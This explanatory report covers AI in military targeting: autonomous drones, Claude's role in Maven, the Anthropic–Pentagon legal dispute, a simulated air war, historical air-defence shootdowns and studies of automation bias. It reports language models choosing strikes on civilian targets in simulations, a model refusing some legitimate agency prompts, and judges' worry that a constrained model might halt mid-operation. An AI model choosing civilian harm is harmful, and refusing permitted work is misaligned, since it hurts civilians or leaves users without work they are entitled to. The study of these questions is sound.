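The strongest military argument for autonomous attack on ground targets is the shortage of people. Russia has more soldiers than Ukraine, both sides hunt drone pilots, and autonomous attack lets one team launch several drones at once. Maksym Savanevskyi of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told LB.ua in October 2026 that it was already impossible to stop the technology's development. Even if he is right, armies can still decide which classes of target their drones may attack, and in which areas.

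### Empty front lines and shared roads

Supporters of autonomous targeting have a good case for narrow use. A drone that attacks only tanks and artillery, inside a small area that civilians have left, would make few errors of distinction. Some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. AI offers that advantage only if the software can call off an attack, and a drone set to destroy everything it detects loses most of it.

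An army that wants to use these drones against a whole supply line cannot limit them to narrow target classes in areas empty of civilians. The Azov officer said that Russian supplies travel by long-haul lorry and train in the rear, then by truck, then by car, and finally in a person's backpack close to the front. There are fewer civilians near the front, but the presence of a car or a person with a backpack does not reliably indicate a military objective. In the rear, lorries carry larger military loads, but they share the roads with civilian traffic.

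Evacuations make it harder to protect civilians by limiting which classes of object a drone can attack and where. A minibus collecting elderly residents belongs to the same object class as one carrying soldiers, and it may enter an area because other civilians have already left. A family walking out with backpacks may look like a supply party. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones fly under operator control until they reach a designated target grid, where onboard software takes over navigation and targeting. A commander who learned of an evacuation could close that grid to later flights, but could not recall a drone that had already lost its link.

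## Large language models in targeting

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work mainly with text, unlike the software on Ukraine's drones, which labels objects in images. Targeting staffs produce a lot of text, including intelligence reports, target files, legal reviews and orders. The US military began using Anthropic's Claude, one such model, in 2024. A dispute over two limits on its use has since reached the federal courts.

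### What a language model can do for a targeting staff

A language model can condense 300 reports about an area into a paragraph. It can turn an officer's question, such as which missile launchers have moved since yesterday, into a database search and give the answer in plain English. It can also draft alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action, and rank them by the officer's criteria.

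Summarising reports is office work, but legal judgements depend on it. If one of 300 reports mentions children at a farmhouse and the summary leaves them out, the commander will assess the expected civilian harm without counting them. An image classifier attaches a confidence score to its output, whereas a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American military programmes that use large language models. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama model for military planning. In March 2025 a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft won a contract for Thunderforge, which is meant to draft operation plans and orders and test them in automated war games. Drinkall separates tools that help commanders understand a situation from tools that propose what to do, and argues that tools that make proposals change which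 options commanders consider. A summary can also do this by leaving something out. If it omits a farmhouse, for example, the commander is unlikely to ask about it.

### Claude's part in Maven

Court records show when the military began using Claude but contain few details about what it uses the model for. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order quotes a Pentagon memo that places Anthropic's technology in "our warfighting systems". In a separate order, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), appeals judges link Claude to "various military operations". Anthropic cannot supply the missing details because it cannot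 see what military users type.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as a late addition to the Maven Smart System that co-ordinates other components. On this account, other models detect objects in images, Claude does not recommend targets directly, and Maven could run without it, though operators would probably have more to do by hand. Forecast International calls its picture of Maven's structure somewhat speculative, but it considers mistaken the assumption in many early commentaries on the war with Iran that Claude was the main source of American targets. One report blamed a "Claude-based system" for the strike on the Minab school.

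The Air Force Times reported that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes, which is compatible with this account. The evidence therefore suggests that Claude helps people assemble and write up targeting decisions, not that it picked the school. But co-ordination may not be a minor role, because if Claude affects which results from other components an officer sees first, it also affects which targets the officer considers.

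### A simulated air war

Drinkall tested how three language models choose targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six anonymous nations in a 14-turn air conflict. On every turn, each nation could choose three actions from a menu of 30, and a separate program summarised the results for the next turn. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a railway station, and five on civilian targets such as a refugee camp. The rest included diplomatic messages and cyber operations. Each model played 30 simulations, with ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

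Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and estimated the civilian casualties from each. Each estimate is the average from three past attacks on similar places, and the estimates range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Runs with at least one such strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
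| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

A run allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 3 × 14), so even Llama chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. These choices came in clusters, possibly partly because of retaliation, since every nation read the same summary of events. Runs with any civilian strikes averaged about five for all three models (the first row of the table divided by the second), so the models differed mainly in how often a run had any. Llama was significantly more likely than either of the other models to attack a civilian target at least once in a run. In the number of civilian strikes per run, only the difference between Llama and Gemini is statistically reliable.

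The region made no reliable difference to strikes on civilian targets, but it did affect strikes on dual-use targets. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini chose 82% more dual-use targets in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe, while Llama chose 48% more in Eastern Europe. Only the region changed between scenarios, so there is no legal reason for the difference. With only ten runs per region, the test could easily have missed smaller effects.

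The menu named each target, so a model that attacked a refugee camp had not misidentified it. The test therefore does not measure misidentification, the error the attackers apparently made in Minab. It does not measure proportionality either, because the harm score, like the American casualty cut-off value, leaves out military advantage. The harm score also leaves out civilians near military targets.

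Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been aggressive because half the actions on their menu were strikes, and that the study had no human players for comparison. The models also played governments, whereas a targeting staff could reject a model's suggestion. Drinkall points out that only people can break IHL, so the results show what a model might propose.

Newer models have since replaced all three, and Claude was not in the test, so these percentages are not error rates for current systems. Drinkall thinks such tendencies could survive retraining for military use, which is plausible, but the study did not test it. The difference in the models' behavior under identical conditions is a more durable finding, so a military choosing between two current models would need to run a test like this on both.

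### Stating, refusing and applying the law

A model can state a rule, refuse an order that breaks it, or apply it to a doubtful case, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. *ARMOR 2025*, the 2026 test of military doctrine, uses multiple-choice questions, so it mostly measures whether models know the rules. Mavi and colleagues (2025), whose study Drinkall describes, gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused.

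A model's refusal is useful when an order is openly illegal, but real orders seldom are. A model might refuse to help bomb a school and still help plan a strike on "building 4, naval compound", which is roughly how the Minab school appeared in American records. Refusal rates may also differ between public and military versions of a model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, found that the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

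To apply the proportionality rule, a model needs facts about who is in the building and what the strike would achieve, and it must then make a judgement for which the law provides no scale. It can recite Article 51 without doing either. If an officer asks a model to justify a strike expected to kill six civilians, it can cite the article and explain why six deaths are not excessive. It can probably argue the opposite just as well. An officer who asks only for the justification will get a legal argument for a decision already made.

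Drinkall cites research showing that models that do well on single questions often become inconsistent over a series of exchanges, and that small early errors can grow. In the simulations, expected harm per strike rose for all three models as the conflict went on. Testing models on one legal question at a time would not reveal these changes.

### How limits enter a model

Developers begin by training the model, rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. Some also write down principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Training affects the model's behaviour wherever it runs, but nobody can read the resulting rule in the model's code or be sure how it will work in a new situation.

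Whoever deploys the model can add system instructions that it receives before the user's request. For example, a military could instruct it to list every civilian building within 500 metres of a target. These instructions are easy to inspect and change, but the model may not follow them reliably. Developers can also run separate monitoring software, which on commercial Claude can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

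The last kind of limit is a usage policy, in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

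### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, with those two prohibitions in force. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

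On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

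The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave some, including the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). The war with Iran began on 28 February, while Claude was still in military systems. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

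Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do so. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. Lin also concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism.

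The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

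That worry makes more sense for limits trained into a model than for the contractual limits in dispute, because a trained tendency to refuse might stop a model in the middle of an operation, while a contract clause cannot. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a fair reason for the Pentagon to be cautious about Claude, but it is also a reason not to let any language model control weapons, as Anthropic argued.

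Anthropic has so far won its challenge to one designation and lost its challenge to the other. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

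### Who should set the limits

The case for letting the developer set limits is that it knows its own models. Anthropic said its proposals came from understanding how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A supplier that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task. But one company's limit constrains the Pentagon only if its rivals adopt it too, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

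The Pentagon's case is that commanders answer for attacks and voters can remove the politicians above them, whereas Amodei is unelected. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or set conditions on its use creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If so, that arrangement would have been unworkable during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. The government's lawyer also told the appeals court that Anthropic might add new limits later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

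These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it may do, but weaker reasons to punish a company for declining. Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves the user to decide what is lawful, which is often the hardest part of applying the proportionality rule. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations, but it has cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm.

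A legislature could set one rule for every developer and branch of the military after a public debate. The courts cannot do this by interpreting procurement laws. The law in Lin's case, which Congress wrote in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage, does not address whether a language model may control a weapon. Legislation is slow, and a detailed rule based on what today's models can do might soon be out of date. Congress is still the best placed of the three to decide which uses to prohibit, because its rules would bind Anthropic's competitors as well as the Pentagon. Congress would need developers and military testers to report honestly on how often the models fail.

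Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the work Claude reportedly does in Maven, where people formally approve each strike. Forecast International argues that when staff cannot realistically check the steps behind a target, there is almost no difference between a system that gives advice and one that must perform reliably by itself. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not cover cases where an officer approves a model's draft without having time to read the reports behind it.

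## Patriot and Vincennes: official findings on people and automated air defence

Air defence crews have worked with automated weapons since the 1980s, and military inquiries have examined three of their mistakes in detail. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot had misclassified both aircraft, and its operators did not catch the errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misreported what the plane was doing.

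Patriot and Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. Aegis has similar settings.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

A Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet in the early hours of 23 March 2003, as the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards it. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Friendly aircraft answer an electronic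 query with a code, through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not answer, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

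One of the eight factors was firing doctrine and training. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not concentrate on recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A person decided to launch, but had very little to check the classification against. The software had already used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria. The missing reply may also have looked like separate confirmation of the threat, but anyone who treated it that way was counting the same evidence twice.

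US Central Command also investigated. It blamed the failed IFF and found no negligence, because the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes.

### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before the system engaged anything. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of human factors after the shootdowns.

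Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. The first available launcher therefore fired. When the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the missile, it picked up the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

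The standby order had put a person back into the process, but that person controlled only whether the launchers were ready. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold "these young men" responsible.

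### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or almost 1,400 a day on average, while the enemy fired an average of one missile every three days.

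Patriot had only nine real missiles to engage, and two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to believe a threat symbol needs to know this figure. The rate per sortie, two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 or about one in 20,500, makes the system look far more reliable. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when real threats are rare, as is also the case for software that searches a city for a few fighters.

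The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that weak data links could leave a battery "very much alone". More control would help little without better information, and the Tornado's crew might still have died if the same operators had run the system entirely by hand.

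### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Hawley traces the overreliance to decisions the Army made long before 2003. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error, but Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

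That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came to trust automatic mode, then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

The Army's training emphasised what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". Drills can prepare a crew to fire quickly, but they don't teach it to notice when a familiar symbol makes no sense. Long shifts make such errors harder to notice. Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's organisation how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and that it may be unreasonable to expect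 them to do it reliably.

*Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, when the Pentagon buys software. Contractors usually design a system from fixed requirements, and the people who will operate it try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer without restarting it for long enough for the error to matter.

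This argument accounts well for poor displays and known faults that nobody fixed, but less well for the use of automatic mode in 2003, because the Army adopted that practice years after it bought the system and against its own original guidance.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus climbed normally inside a civilian air corridor. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Two missiles from the Vincennes hit the Airbus about seven minutes after take-off.

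The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared data tapes from the Vincennes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily, but several crew members remembered it descending or flying far below its true altitude.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitudes crew members recalled |
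|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 and 11,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 6,000 to 10,000 feet |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories may have formed after the missiles hit. One crew member's figure of 7,800 feet matched the altitude of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after impact. But at least one petty officer had called out a falling altitude before Rogers fired. Investigators never fully explained why, though he may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

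One operator had also announced that the aircraft was an F-14, after his console showed an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used. He had selected the airliner's track, but the zone his console was querying stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen the captain used. Everyone could see the mistaken label, but that screen could not show altitude in real time, and the evidence against the label appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles.

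Rogers's chief adviser on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout in front of him. He told investigators that the data meant nothing to him at that moment because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, some of the crew thought the aircraft was a regular airliner.

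Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, but might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer system alone. The officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought they might have been pivotal, whereas Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive. Rogers had his superior's agreement to fire at 20 nautical miles but had held back, so later reports probably influenced him. But the aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute, and he would soon have had to decide whether to fire even without them.

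The Pentagon admitted the error and cleared the captain and crew (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The US military was judging its own forces, and the investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

### Too much trust and too little

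*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's CSET, uses these cases to compare the Army and the Navy. Patriot and Aegis offer almost the same levels of automation, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several sailors help identify each track, which they could do manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. It also taught them that the equipment could fail. The study concludes that an organisation can build in a bias towards the machine or towards its people, and that either bias can lead to disaster.

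The contrast is useful, but the evidence for the Navy's side is thin. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may reflect lessons the Navy learned from it. They also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which goes further than the official findings. Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending an IFF code of the kind airliners use, but military aircraft can send such codes too.

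The Vincennes crew trusted the machine too little when they disregarded correct altitude data, but they also trusted a single IFF reading too much, and their senior officers trusted colleagues without checking. A general instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner. A second source of information would have been more useful in both cases: a wider air picture for the Patriot crew, and the airliner's altitude on the large screen for Rogers.

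These cases can't show how often people catch a machine's errors, because inquiries follow disasters and seldom examine times when a crew held its fire. Controlled experiments are better suited to that question.

### Friend or foe, civilian or military

The Patriot crews mistook friendly aircraft for enemies, and the rule of distinction does not cover an army's accidental attacks on its own side. Only the Vincennes crew had to decide whether the target was civilian, as distinction requires. Telling friend from foe is also easier in one respect, because an air force can fit its aircraft with equipment that answers a query in code, which a family in a house does not have.

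How a system treats missing information matters for both questions. Patriot counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. On the Vincennes, a crew member entered the airliner as "unknown-assumed enemy" when it left the coast, and Rogers later counted its failure to answer radio warnings against it. Fogarty found that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

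Additional Protocol I requires people whose status is in doubt to be presumed civilians, the opposite of the "assumed enemy" label. The label did not by itself authorise an attack, and a warship's crew must allow for the possibility that an unknown aircraft will attack. But it meant that the airliner was presumed hostile until evidence showed otherwise, and its silence could not provide that evidence. Staff who prepared the Minab strike may have similarly misread a lack of information from Maven.

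The comparison is weaker for time pressure, because planners working through a list of buildings usually set their own pace, while a crew that believes a missile is coming has to react at the enemy's.

### Changes after the shootdowns

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of combat, and that the coalition was lucky Iraq sent no more missiles for it to intercept. He also warns that operators who trust the automation too little could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

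By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right. It had added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

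Fogarty recommended giving Aegis an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the IFF query follow the selected track. He also suggested exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners among simulated attackers. Crist wanted the Navy to measure how stress affects crews.

Aegis crews have since made another serious mistake under pressure. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incidents to several factors, including the strike group's arrival in the Red Sea only a week earlier and a drone and cruise missile attack that Yemen's Houthi forces had just launched against it, which put extra stress on the crews and their equipment.

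## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine's advice to use force

Controlled experiments can measure how often people rightly overrule a machine and how often they wrongly ignore it. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject good automated advice, the opposite of automation bias. Researchers have found signs of both in simulated decisions about the use of force.

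### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether a military aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

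Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and the results fit that prediction. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20% of the algorithm's opinions. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and few participants were near the top of the scale for AI background.

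Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice may be right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the algorithm was right. Counting only trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

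The cadets also had higher practice scores than the public (77% correct against 52%), but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores and for background in AI. The researchers suggest that military education helps. That is plausible, but West Point also selects its students, and the public took the test three years earlier, so either difference could also contribute to the gap.

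Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The cadets' total of 516 trials almost exactly matches the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), which suggests that it includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with them. About 258 of those trials would have had correct advice, and cadets kept their first answer in 229. If their first answers were right as often as during practice, about 199 of the 229 were already correct. That leaves about 30 cases in which cadets rejected correct advice and 29 in which they accepted it.

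### Random advice about a missile strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants play a drone operator with only their memory to rely on. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

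The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. In fact, its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants about half the time.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
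| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online experiment reproduced the laboratory result with a larger and more varied sample, although the same team ran both. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine gave its advice in a text box, participants changed their identification in 65% of disagreements. In both experiments, participants were less willing to abandon a first judgement that the target was civilian.

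Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but participants had little information for judging the robot and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the laboratory, those who deferred to the robot had started with an average confidence of 49%, compared with 66% for those who kept their initial judgment.

The number of disagreements was a clue. If a person is right 70% of the time, a robot is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should disagree in

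0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of trials,

or about four out of 12. Six disagreements suggested that something was wrong, but few people would notice such a small difference. The experiments therefore show how readily uncertain people defer to an adviser whose quality they cannot judge. They do not show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine, since nobody received advice from a human.

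### Soldiers who gave the machine little weight

Studies of military participants have found less deference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 Australian trainee officers in 2024. Each watched 12 short clips as if through the camera of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

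Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the officers' decisions. In one series of clips, the officers did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their estimates for the sharper video imply that the officers decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera. Correct labels might have prevented some of those mistaken shots, but there was no sign that they did. Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

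A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

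This is the most relevant sample, but a preference for human sources does not show that reviewers catch a machine's errors. Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 70% of those that software proposes. They prefer the analysts' proposals, but they still approve most of the software's, and the 30% they reject may not be the mistaken ones.

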